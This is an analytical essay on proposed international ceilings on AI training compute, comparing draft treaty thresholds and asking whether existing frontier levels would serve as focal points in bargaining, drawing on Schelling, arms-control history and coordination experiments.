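# Existing levels as focal points in negotiating an international ceiling on AI training compute

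## What is a compute ceiling, and what levels have been proposed?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A compute ceiling is an agreed maximum of training compute for any one model. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several international agreements around such a ceiling, mainly to prevent anyone from building AI that humans could not control. Their proposed ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Governments that took up the idea would have to resolve this disagreement, and one obvious choice would be the level that the largest training runs have already reached. Whether rivals would find that level the easiest to accept depends on how people bargain, what states have done with arms in the past, and whether anyone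 can measure the level.

### FLOP and powers of ten

A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer predicts the next fragment of a text (a token), measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, then repeats this for trillions of tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

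FLOP measures an amount of computation, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses Nvidia's H100 AI chip, which performs 989 trillion operations a second, as its standard of comparison. At that speed, a thousand H100s would complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days and 10²⁷ FLOP in 32 years. A hundred thousand H100s would complete 10²⁷ FLOP in almost four months. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at full speed.

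Powers of ten suit compute ceilings because training compute has grown so fast. The compute used to train the top models grew 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, according to figures cited in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). That is roughly 4.5-fold a year, or tenfold every eighteen months. At that rate, the difference between 3 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about two months of growth, so negotiators would argue mainly about the exponent.

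They would also have to agree on what to count. Scher and colleagues count the main training run on large datasets, as well as later fine-tuning (which adapts a model) and reinforcement learning (which rewards it for good results). Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, also counts data preparation in the appendices to his essay *Keep the Future Human*. If another AI model produced the data, he includes the compute behind that model, back to the point where a human made a significant change. Other researchers would count only the main run. Two treaties with the same ceiling could therefore permit quite different models.

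### Why limit compute?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit where Scher and colleagues work, would prefer to limit what models can do. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then a dangerous model would already exist. They can estimate the number of training operations before they start. One government might also be able to prove that number to another. The United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes training compute among the things a verification system could confirm.

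Large training runs need hardware that very few firms can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that ASML builds all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines for advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could plausibly monitor a supply chain that narrow. Aguirre, in the chapter *How to not build AGI*, compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

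Chips already in use are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had located the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, chiefly by satellite, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site a tenth as large is harder to identify because its cooling equipment is much like that of a hospital or hotel. A thousand H100s can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks, so a low ceiling would be far harder for inspectors to verify than a high one.

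The other attraction of compute is its link with capability. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, attribute the link to "scaling laws", the observed tendency of models to improve as developers use more compute to train them. This tendency is empirical, and it assumes that methods stay the same. Aguirre concedes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Better algorithms weaken the link further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year; if that continued for five years, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough for what had once required about 2.4 × 10²⁶. Their draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as training, because models would otherwise keep improving under a fixed ceiling.

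### Two meanings of "freeze at the current level"

Suppose that Country A has trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that Country B has never gone above 10²⁵, and that the two agree to freeze training at the current level. They might mean a common ceiling, which sets one limit for all parties. Both could then go up to 8 × 10²⁵, so B could increase its training compute eightfold and catch up with A. Or they might mean an own-level freeze, which holds each party at the level it has itself reached. B would then have to stay at 10²⁵, and A would keep its lead for as long as the treaty lasts. Both governments could sincerely favour a freeze at the current level without realising that they have different treaties in mind.

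Even a common ceiling would not make the two countries equal, because it limits the size of each model but not how many models a country trains, how many chips it owns or how widely it uses its AI.

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues obliges every party to ban training runs above a common threshold, at home and by anyone within its jurisdiction. Existing models of any size may stay in use, but no one may give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Aguirre also wants a common hard limit, imposed by every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems.

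### The proposed levels

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the best-known early demand for a ceiling, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It gave no number, but asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, which they did not do. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the leading language model, eight days earlier. The letter in effect proposed a temporary common ceiling at the frontier, meaning the most capable model in existence. Other laboratories could catch up with OpenAI, but none could go further. People could understand this limit without knowing what a FLOP was, but it was imprecise. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, and "powerful" might refer to compute, the number of parameters or test results, so a laboratory could not have known in advance whether a planned model would break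 the pause.

Proposals with specific numbers followed later that year. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI development above an agreed threshold, which Scholefield and colleagues report as 10²¹ FLOP. They also found thresholds of 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP in their review of the early proposals. The campaign group PauseAI combined a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with a test of whether a model would probably exceed GPT-4's capabilities, but admitted that this is hard to predict.

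Many of the compute thresholds in this literature would trigger regulation rather than a ban. Koopmanschap and Barten separate strict thresholds, above which nobody may train, from regulated thresholds, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring. Of the eight proposals they compared, four specify a strict limit. Three are by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Aguirre. The fourth is *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport to prevent superintelligence for twenty years.

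| Proposal | Strict limit on training compute | Lower threshold | Standing of the strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP: approval and monitoring | A best guess, open to negotiation |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | A strict limit in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison; a trigger for scrutiny in the proposal itself |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP: licence | A strict limit in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison |
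| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP: reporting | A starting point, adjustable later |

The entry at 10²⁵ is the least certain. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a mechanism that stops training runs above a critical size, but they mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an "initial ceiling" that regulatory proposals often cite, above which runs would face more scrutiny. That seems closer to a licensing threshold than a ban. Koopmanschap and Barten still class it as strict, and their classification deserves some weight because Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers.

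The highest strict limit in the table is a thousand times the lowest, a difference equal to about four and a half years of growth in training compute at the historical pace. MIRI estimates that a training run of 10²⁴ operations costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²⁷ would cost around a billion.

The limits also fall on both sides of the frontier at the time they were proposed. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models close behind the best of 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Their ceiling would have prohibited training either model from scratch again. In March 2025, Aguirre proposed a ceiling above any training run up to that date, so it would not have stopped anyone immediately. All four limits are round powers of ten, and none is the measured size of an actual run. The 2023 letter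 was vague, but it came closer to naming an existing level.

The same worry about AI can lead even one person to propose very different ceilings. Andrea Miotti wrote the treaty with a threshold of 10²¹ and, within about two years, co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, which sets a strict limit of 10²⁷, a million times higher. The two plans differ in design, though, and the later one requires licences from 10²⁵ upwards.

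### Why the number is a matter for bargaining

MIRI's team acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model. It calls its thresholds current best guesses and expects negotiators to revisit them. If researchers knew the dangerous amount, negotiators could set the ceiling safely below it and would have little left to dispute. Without that knowledge, each government can be expected to judge a proposed ceiling by what it would have to give up. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would require both American and Chinese developers to stop training at a scale they had already reached by 2025. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, the leading developers of that year could have kept scaling up for some time, and those behind them for longer. A government might well prefer any of these ceilings to an unlimited race and still care a great deal about which one is chosen.

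The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Neither threshold prohibits larger training runs. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats such a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and the campaign group ControlAI would likewise require developers to get a training licence at 10²⁵. These thresholds may still influence expectations about a ceiling. A reader of MIRI's explanation of its thresholds warned that officials might dismiss 10²⁴ simply because no regulator had set a threshold that low.

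The first number may matter even though most drafts allow for revision. Miotti's treaty would have the parties meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold. But under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical director can change the ceiling alone for only thirty days. After that, the change needs the consent of an executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China. If either vetoes the change, the old ceiling applies. A side that gets a favourable figure into the original text would therefore have a good chance of keeping it, so both have reason to fight over it at the outset.

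As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to be formally negotiating a ceiling on training compute. The drafts come from research institutes, campaign groups and independent authors. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist. They judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt, and proposed that governments begin with transparency and confidence-building measures.

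## Why would negotiators settle on a level that already exists?

If the United States and China opened talks on a compute ceiling, each would probably consider many ceilings better than none but strongly prefer some of them to others. They would then need a reason to settle on one number. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, studied this kind of problem in the 1950s with nuclear rivals in mind. His theory of focal points gives the best-known reason for expecting negotiators to agree on an existing level. It also gives reason for doubt, because an existing level is seldom the only conspicuous number.

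### Schelling's argument

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) starts from a puzzle about ordinary haggling. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and the seller would accept anything above $15,000. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale. If the seller asks for $19,000, the buyer knows the seller would take less, and if the buyer offers $16,000, the seller knows the buyer would pay more. Schelling writes that "there is no resting place," because whatever price they mention, at least one of them would retreat rather than lose the sale, and the other knows it.

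In 1956 he looked to bargaining tactics for a solution. The buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price went above $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than the house was worth, and a seller who understood this would accept $16,000. Governments do something similar when they rouse public opinion against concessions, or when they negotiate under a law that only the legislature can change. But both sides can use this tactic, and if the seller has meanwhile bet against taking less than $19,000, the sale falls through even though both wanted it.

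Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) offers another answer. What one side will concede depends on what it expects the other to accept, which depends on what the other expects of it, and so on. Talks can finish only at a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat. Schelling argues that the parties often find this point because it stands out from the alternatives by being simple, unique or familiar from precedent. Such a focal point may plainly favour one side. It gives negotiators a place to stop conceding. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can fall back to 50 and hold firm, but falling back to 49 would suggest that more concessions will follow.

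The same reasoning applies to compute. A government that had asked for a ceiling of 10²⁸ FLOP could fall back to the size of the largest training run so far and explain that this ceiling would allow runs as large as any already done, but no larger. If it fell back to a third of that size, it would have no comparable reason for stopping there, and its opponents would press it to concede more.

### Five possible treaties

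A simple game shows why it matters that a level is conspicuous. Two governments each write down a ceiling without consulting the other, choosing any power of ten from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP. If they write the same number, it becomes the treaty ceiling; otherwise there is no treaty and both score nothing. Country A leads in AI and wants a high ceiling, while Country B wants a low one.

| Ceiling both write | Points for A | Points for B |
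|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 | 5 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 | 4 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 | 3 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 | 2 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 5 | 1 |

Suppose A is sure that B will write 10²⁴. A scores one point by writing the same and nothing by writing anything else, so it writes 10²⁴, even though it likes that ceiling least. Similar reasoning holds for both countries in every row. Game theorists call such a pair of choices an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. This game has five equilibria, not counting those in which the players randomise, and the definition doesn't determine which one they should choose. If both governments guessed at random, they would match one time in five and average 0.6 points each, which is less than either would get from its worst treaty.

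Now suppose both know that the largest training run so far used 10²⁷ FLOP. The points are the same as before, but each government has reason to expect the other to think of 10²⁷. If B is confident that A will write 10²⁷, B does best to write it too and score two points, even though B would have scored five at the other end of the scale.

But 10²⁶ also stands out, because it is in the middle of the list and gives both countries the same score. If A writes the level of the largest run and B writes the middle number, both get nothing. An existing level therefore helps only if each side believes the other finds it more obvious than the alternatives.

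### From silence to talks

In this game the two governments bargain tacitly, meaning they cannot communicate and must guess what the other will do. Schelling tried similar puzzles on small, informal samples of people. When two people had to divide $100 without speaking, and would get nothing if their claims came to more than that, 36 out of 40 claimed $50. In another puzzle, which involved an existing state of affairs, one player received a sheet of paper marked with an X and the other a blank sheet, and each could change their own sheet. They won only if exactly one X remained, in which case its holder got $3 and the other player $2. Of those who started with the X, 18 out of 22 kept it. Of those who started with the blank sheet, 14 out of 19 left it blank, although they would have earned more if both players had switched. Schelling's explanation was that the status quo is more obvious than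 change.

These samples were very small, and the players had only a dollar at stake. Later laboratory work has found that focal points are much less effective when the parties' interests differ.

Governments negotiating a ceiling could talk to each other, but Schelling argues that even negotiators who can discuss any number must form expectations about where the other will stop. He admits that this would be only a guess if it rested on the puzzles alone, so he adds observations of real bargains. When governments had to share the cost of the United Nations' relief programme after the Second World War, they considered many formulas and settled on one per cent of gross national product. That was the roundest number available, but the United States had also preferred it, so the example doesn't show how much of the outcome was due to the number's simplicity and how much to American influence.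 The same difficulty would arise with a ceiling at today's frontier if the leading country backed it.

Talking also lets a government that dislikes the obvious number ask for compensation elsewhere in the treaty, or try to change which number is obvious. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a tax of $25 without communicating, and most respondents split it $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most respondents in both positions split the tax equally. The number that stood out depended on the information they were given. Officials could draw attention to the frontier by bringing a list of the largest training runs, or to round powers of ten by bringing a list of existing legal thresholds. Much of the bargaining may therefore be over the agenda and the background papers.

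A purely tacit ceiling is conceivable. Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted in 2005) gives the example of nuclear testing, which the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped for some time without a formal agreement, each expecting the other to resume if it did. Tacit limits have to be simple and coincide with some natural benchmark, because the two sides cannot explain details to each other. The size of the largest existing training run might serve as that benchmark. But each side would need to see what the other was training, and a training run is much easier to hide than a large nuclear explosion, so an explicit treaty with inspections seems more likely.

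### Two roles of the status quo

If the buyer and seller of a house cannot agree, the buyer keeps the money and the seller keeps the house. The status quo is then the no-deal outcome, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. In talks about a freeze, the status quo is also a proposal that the parties might adopt. The no-deal outcome and the freeze can be nearly the same. For example, if neither of two rivals is building new weapons, failure to agree leaves them about where a freeze would have left them.

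In AI, the present level differs from the outcome without a deal because training compute keeps growing. At the historical rate of about 4.5-fold a year, the compute used in the largest training run would grow about twentyfold in two years without a deal and about ninetyfold in three. Governments would have to restrain their own companies to stay at the present level.

The value each country places on having no deal also determines which ceilings it will consider. In the game above, failure was worth nothing to either country. Suppose instead that A expects to win an unlimited race and values no deal at 2.5 points. It would now rather race than accept 10²⁴ or 10²⁵. If the largest run so far had used 10²⁵ FLOP, A would reject a freeze at that level even if it was the first number everyone thought of. If A later became more afraid of losing control of its own AI, it would value racing less,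 and the lower ceilings would become acceptable again. A ceiling's prominence can help the parties settle on it only if both prefer it to no deal.

Some familiar arguments for the present level fail once this distinction is made. Inertia does not favour that level, because the easy course is to let compute grow. It is also wrong to claim that nobody would lose anything under a freeze. A company that has paid for data centres to train a model five times larger than its last one would lose a great deal, even though it kept every model it had. Governments would see a substantial loss only if they compared the treaty with what they expected to have next year, rather than with what they have today.

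The argument from conspicuousness holds up better, because people can notice the largest run so far whatever would happen without a treaty. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two commanders who could not communicate had to draw a boundary between their troops, and most people given the puzzle chose a river. But unlike a river, the largest run can change during talks. If talks on compute lasted eighteen months, it could grow tenfold, and "the existing level" might refer to the level on the day the delegates sat down or on the day they signed.

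Negotiators could solve this by agreeing on a cut-off date. Mikhail Troitskiy, a scholar of arms control, mentions a precedent in a chapter of Schuessler and van der Rijt's *Focal Points in Negotiation* (2019). The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed only states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 to keep such weapons. A date is easy to agree on only if the parties do not mind much who falls on which side of it. With compute growing this fast, a few months could matter to a country that was about to finish a much larger run.

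### How good are the reasons for the present level?

Most amounts of training compute differ only in degree. Schelling thought that enemies in a limited war could keep to a ban on all nuclear weapons far more easily than to a limit on their size, because no particular size stood out. The compute used in the largest training run so far is one of the few amounts that stand out. Developers have completed runs up to that size and none beyond it, so runs above and below it differ in kind as well as in size.

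The present level may not be unique, however. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked where they would go to meet a partner. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads went to four different ones. "The present level" could be like the crossroads. It might mean a common ceiling for all countries or a freeze of each country at its own level, and negotiators might also differ over which computation to count. Each reading is simple, but two governments that chose different ones would not have agreed on anything.

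A second attraction of a common ceiling at the frontier is that it would not force developers back below a scale they had already reached, as MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling would. The leader could still lose its advantage in model size. Country A might regard that lead as a possession and resent losing it as much as it would resent a cut in scale.

Schelling saw a related advantage in a complete ban on nuclear tests. Such a ban would distribute gains and losses somewhat arbitrarily between the two powers, but part of its appeal might be that circumstances, rather than either side, had dictated the terms. Conceding to circumstances is less humiliating than conceding to a rival. The frontier of AI has this advantage only in part. Its level would already exist before the negotiations, but the other delegations would know which companies and which country had produced it.

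Negotiators who choose the present level also don't have to agree on what is dangerous. Schelling warned that arms limits that depend on detailed strategic analysis are hard to negotiate, because experts disagree and their conclusions soon go out of date. During the test-ban talks, for example, someone discovered between two conferences that tests would be harder to detect than everyone had thought. A ceiling at the present frontier would not lose its basis whenever researchers revised their estimate of the danger. But because it isn't based on such an estimate, it offers no assurance of safety. A government that thinks today's largest models are already too risky, or that they are harmless, has no reason to accept their size as the limit.

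Experience partly fills that gap. People have used models trained at the existing scale without a catastrophe, which nobody can say of a model ten times larger. This is some evidence that the existing scale is safe, and officials can understand it without any theory. But the newest and largest models have the shortest record, perhaps only a few months. The evidence also concerns particular models rather than a number of FLOP. Developers with better algorithms could use the same amount of compute to train a much more capable model that nobody has experience with.

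### Zero, round numbers and the middle

Zero is the strongest rival to existing levels as a focal point in arms control generally. The main powers fighting in Europe during the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other's armies. Schelling doubts that they could have settled tacitly on "some gas", which would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" needed no explanation. States have since banned chemical and biological weapons entirely.

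Zero is a less simple ceiling for compute. Every statistical model takes some computation to fit, including those that forecast the weather or screen for tumours, so a literal ceiling of zero would rule out much of modern science. Negotiators could instead ban all new training of general-purpose models, but the ban would lose much of its simplicity because they would have to define "general-purpose".

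Cheating also brings a larger advantage under a low limit. Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a small hidden arsenal matters more when everyone else has few weapons. Troitskiy similarly argues that if nuclear weapons were abolished, a state that secretly built just a few would gain a decisive advantage. He treats keeping "current" numbers as one of the rival solutions. A secret training run of a given size would likewise put its owner further ahead under a low ceiling than under a high one, so the present level has this advantage over zero.

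Round numbers are a closer rival to existing levels. Schelling asked 41 people to name a sum of money, which they would receive if they all named the same one. All but three chose a power of ten. The proposed strict compute ceilings also tend to be round numbers, as do the legal thresholds that governments have already adopted. In their introduction, Schuessler and van der Rijt discuss NATO members' military spending target of two per cent of national output. Nobody could show that two per cent was better than 1.97421 per cent, but it is hard to imagine a summit adopting the second figure.

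Rounding to a power of ten can change a limit far more than rounding to two per cent does. Suppose that the largest run so far used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Rounding down to 10²⁶ would cut the permitted size to a third, while rounding up to 10²⁷ would more than triple it, which is about ten months of growth at the historical rate. Negotiators who had agreed in principle to stop at the frontier might therefore reopen the original dispute by looking for a round number.

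They might also split the difference. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 contains a well-documented example, which Melamud and Schuessler reconstruct in the same volume. The treaty provides for inspections at the site of a suspected nuclear test if enough members of a 51-seat council vote for one. The United States wanted a third of the council to be sufficient, or 17 votes. Russia, China, India and Pakistan wanted three-quarters, or 38. The second group later came down to two-thirds, which is 34 votes, and the chairman of the talks proposed a simple majority of 26. Almost everyone accepted this except China, which offered 30, exactly halfway between 26 and 34. With the deadline close, the others gave in. (The treaty has never entered into force, but for other reasons.)

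The midpoint looked natural, but its value depended on which two numbers the parties were splitting. Halfway between the opening demands of 17 and 38 would have been 27 or 28. China could propose 30 because 34 was still under negotiation, though by then China was almost alone in defending it. Melamud and Schuessler also argue that the choice between 26 and 30 made little practical difference to the United States, which could expect to find enough friendly votes either way. That must have made the compromise easier to accept.

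For compute, the midpoint is ambiguous even when the ends are fixed. Halfway between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ in ordinary arithmetic is about 5 × 10²⁶. Halfway between the exponents is 25.5, which gives about 3 × 10²⁵, roughly a sixteenth as much. The side that wanted a high ceiling would presumably argue for the first midpoint, and the side that wanted a low one would argue for the second. Either side could also shift the midpoint by opening with a more extreme demand. The largest run so far has the advantage that an exaggerated opening bid does not change it.

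### Principles before numbers

All of this assumes that negotiators would mainly argue about the number, but Troitskiy doubts that they would. He sorts the solutions found in arms-control agreements into three groups. He judges that most have nothing to do with focal points. Others rest on a focal point with a conspicuous alternative nearby, and the rest on one that stands alone. He calls a focal point with a nearby alternative "non-equilibrium", although it may well be an equilibrium in the game theorists' sense used above.

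His leading example of a number that needed no focal point comes from New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons from 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 missile launchers and bombers. Senior negotiators have said that neither side regarded these figures as a major concession and that they were fairly easy to agree on. Monitoring and verification often cause more trouble. The treaty also did not adopt an existing limit, since 1,550 is about 30 per cent below the previous agreement's ceiling of 2,200, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

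In Troitskiy's account, the hard part is choosing a focal principle, a conspicuous rule from which numbers then follow. For example, in the talks on tanks, artillery and other conventional forces in Europe, the Soviet side had larger forces and wanted both alliances to reduce by the same proportion, while NATO wanted both to end up with equal totals. Each could call its principle fair. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted NATO's principle in 1988, and the parties signed a treaty with detailed numbers in 1990.

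"Freeze at the current level" could mean one ceiling for all parties or a freeze of each party at its own level, which raises a similar dispute. A common ceiling resembles NATO's equal totals, while separate freezes preserve the existing ratio between the parties, as equal proportional cuts would have done. If Troitskiy is right, the United States and China would spend most of their time on this choice, and on whether to limit compute or capability. Once they had agreed that nobody may train a model larger than the largest so far, they could find the number by measurement.

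Agreement may be harder to reach on compute than it was on warheads. Troitskiy supports his view with cases and negotiators' recollections rather than a systematic count. More importantly, he explains the easy agreement on warheads by noting that each government already had a strategy and knew roughly how many weapons it required. No government has a comparable doctrine for compute. Troitskiy also finds that arbitrary figures gained influence where calculation was impossible. In the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, took the loss of a quarter of the population and half of industry as the damage that would deter an attacker. These neat figures were a poor measure of what a society could actually bear. A ceiling on compute may be closer to that case than to New START, and conspicuous numbers would then matter more than they usually do in arms control.

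Troitskiy also argues that agreements are less stable when they rest on a focal point with a close rival, because a dissatisfied party can claim that the alternative is just as fair. Such agreements can still last, as the American–Soviet ban on intermediate-range missiles did for three decades. By his criterion, a ceiling at the present frontier would be vulnerable. A country that was behind could later ask for the nearest round number above it, and one that had become more worried could ask to return to an earlier year's level.

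The end of New START is a warning against relying too much on existing limits. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year after it expired, though without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The limits were in writing, both countries had lived under them for years, and neither would have had to give up any weapon the treaty allowed. President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea. But Washington never formally replied, as Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, and the United States said it would seek a new and better one.

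## Do focal points still work when the parties want different things?

Experiments since Schelling's have confirmed that people are good at finding a conspicuous option when they only need to make the same choice. A conspicuous option helps much less when each side prefers a different outcome, as the United States and China probably would in choosing a compute ceiling. Its influence then depends on how the bargaining works and whether a roughly equal division is available. People also favour existing arrangements for reasons unrelated to focal points, and those reasons can support different ceilings.

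### When any answer will do

Schelling's best-known question was where and when to meet a stranger in New York without communicating beforehand. Many of his students chose noon at the Grand Central Station clock, according to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017). New Yorkers who never took the train might have chosen somewhere else.

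Later researchers paid people for matching and compared them with people who had no reason to match. In one test, respondents had to name a year or an English city. Those who gave the first answer that came to mind often named their birth year or home town. Of those paid for giving the same answer as an anonymous partner, most named London and 1990, which was then the current year. They were looking for an answer that their partner would also look for, and the current year was an obvious one. The partners' interests did not conflict, however, because nobody stood to lose anything by settling on 1990.

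### A difference of ten cents

The best-known test with diverging interests is *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich. In a pilot with imaginary money, they asked people in Chicago to choose between the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. Two players would get $100 each if they chose the same building, and nothing otherwise. Ninety per cent chose the Sears Tower. The researchers then made the prizes slightly unequal, so that Player 1 would get $100 and Player 2 $101 if both chose the Sears Tower, and the reverse if both chose the AT&T Building. The share choosing the Sears Tower fell to about 60 per cent.

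In the main experiment, students played for real money with a classmate and chose between the letters X and Y. X was the more conspicuous letter, as the game with equal prizes confirmed. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (2013), a survey by Crawford, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Nagore Iriberri, reports the choices in both versions of the game. The last column below is the chance that a randomly drawn Player 1 and Player 2 would choose the same letter.

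| Conspicuous option | Prizes if both choose it (Player 1, Player 2) | Player 1s choosing it | Player 2s choosing it | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sears Tower | $100, $100 | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Sears Tower | $100, $101 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| Sears Tower | $100, $110 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| X | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| X | $5, $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| X | $5, $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
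| X | $5, $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

When the prizes differed by ten cents, the students matched less often than if they had tossed coins. This happened because most Player 1s chose X, which gave the extra ten cents to Player 2, while most Player 2s chose Y, which gave it to Player 1. When the larger prize was $6 or $10, most players in both roles chose the option that gave them the larger prize, so they again failed to match.

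Crawford and colleagues explain the reversal with a "level-k" model, in which people think only a few steps ahead. Suppose a player thinks there is a 53 per cent chance that the other will insist on their own larger prize. Giving way then earns 0.53 × $5, or $2.65 on average. Insisting earns 0.47 × $5.10, or about $2.40, so the player gives way. If the larger prize is $6, insisting earns $2.82 and the player insists. Because both players reason alike, they fail to match in either case. Governments that could talk would soon notice if both were giving way, but talking would help less if both were insisting.

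The result held up in a similar game that Parravano and Poulsen ran with 288 students, using the letters A and B and three sizes of prize (*Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, 2015). With equal prizes, the chance of a match was 75 per cent for 50 pence, 72 per cent for £5 and 96 per cent for £15. With unequal prizes (50 and 60 pence, £5 and £6, or £15 and £18), it was about 50 per cent at all three sizes. Higher stakes helped people coordinate on the conspicuous letter only when the prizes were equal and they had no reason to disagree about which letter to choose.

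Unequal prizes might make coordination harder because one player ends up with less, or because the players want different outcomes. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated these two possibilities in *The pizza night game* (2020). They imagined a couple choosing between two pizza restaurants, where the wife will enjoy the meal more than the husband whichever they choose. Players in this position coordinated more often than players who preferred different outcomes, even when one got 17 and the other got 4. The main obstacle was disagreement over which outcome to choose. This suggests that countries could still easily settle on a compute ceiling that benefits one of them more, provided that the other had no better ceiling to hope for.

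Keeping the gains secret does not seem to help parties coordinate. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), players saw only their own payoffs. They still took those payoffs into account, although they were useless for coordinating, and conspicuous cues improved their success only slightly.

### Taking what is nearest

The same group had earlier obtained results more favourable to Schelling. *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which each player had a base on a grid, and discs worth various amounts of money lay between the bases. The players claimed discs without communicating and kept what they claimed, unless both claimed the same disc, in which case both got nothing. A disc's position did not affect its value or who could take it, but it suggested an obvious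 division in which each player took the discs nearest their own base.

Many players followed that suggestion even when it favoured the other side. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) report in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review of the field, that when one disc was worth 6 and the other 5, more than three-quarters of players claimed the one nearer their own base. The average pair could expect to win 65 per cent of the money, compared with 49 per cent when both discs were equally far from the two bases. The benefit shrank as the discs became more unequal. Pairs could expect 51 per cent instead of 46 with discs worth 8 and 3, and 37 per cent instead of 35 with discs worth 10 and 1.

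Position worked where the letter X had failed because nearness suggested which discs belonged to which player. In the letter game, each option was a complete settlement, with both players' prizes printed beside it on the instruction sheet. A student who chose X had to endorse a deal that visibly favoured one side, and nothing about the letter indicated who deserved more. A common ceiling is more like the letter game, because both governments must accept one number and each can see whom it favours. If each country instead froze its compute at its own existing level, it would keep what it already has, which is more like each player claiming particular discs on the grid.

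Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, again found that players claimed discs near them on the grid more often than distant ones, but even there, some players declined the advantage that the layout gave them.

### When the players can negotiate

The players in these games could not communicate, but governments would. *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014) studied pairs who had 90 seconds to negotiate by making and withdrawing claims that both could see. The players were 312 students at the University of East Anglia, and each played 18 games against changing opponents.

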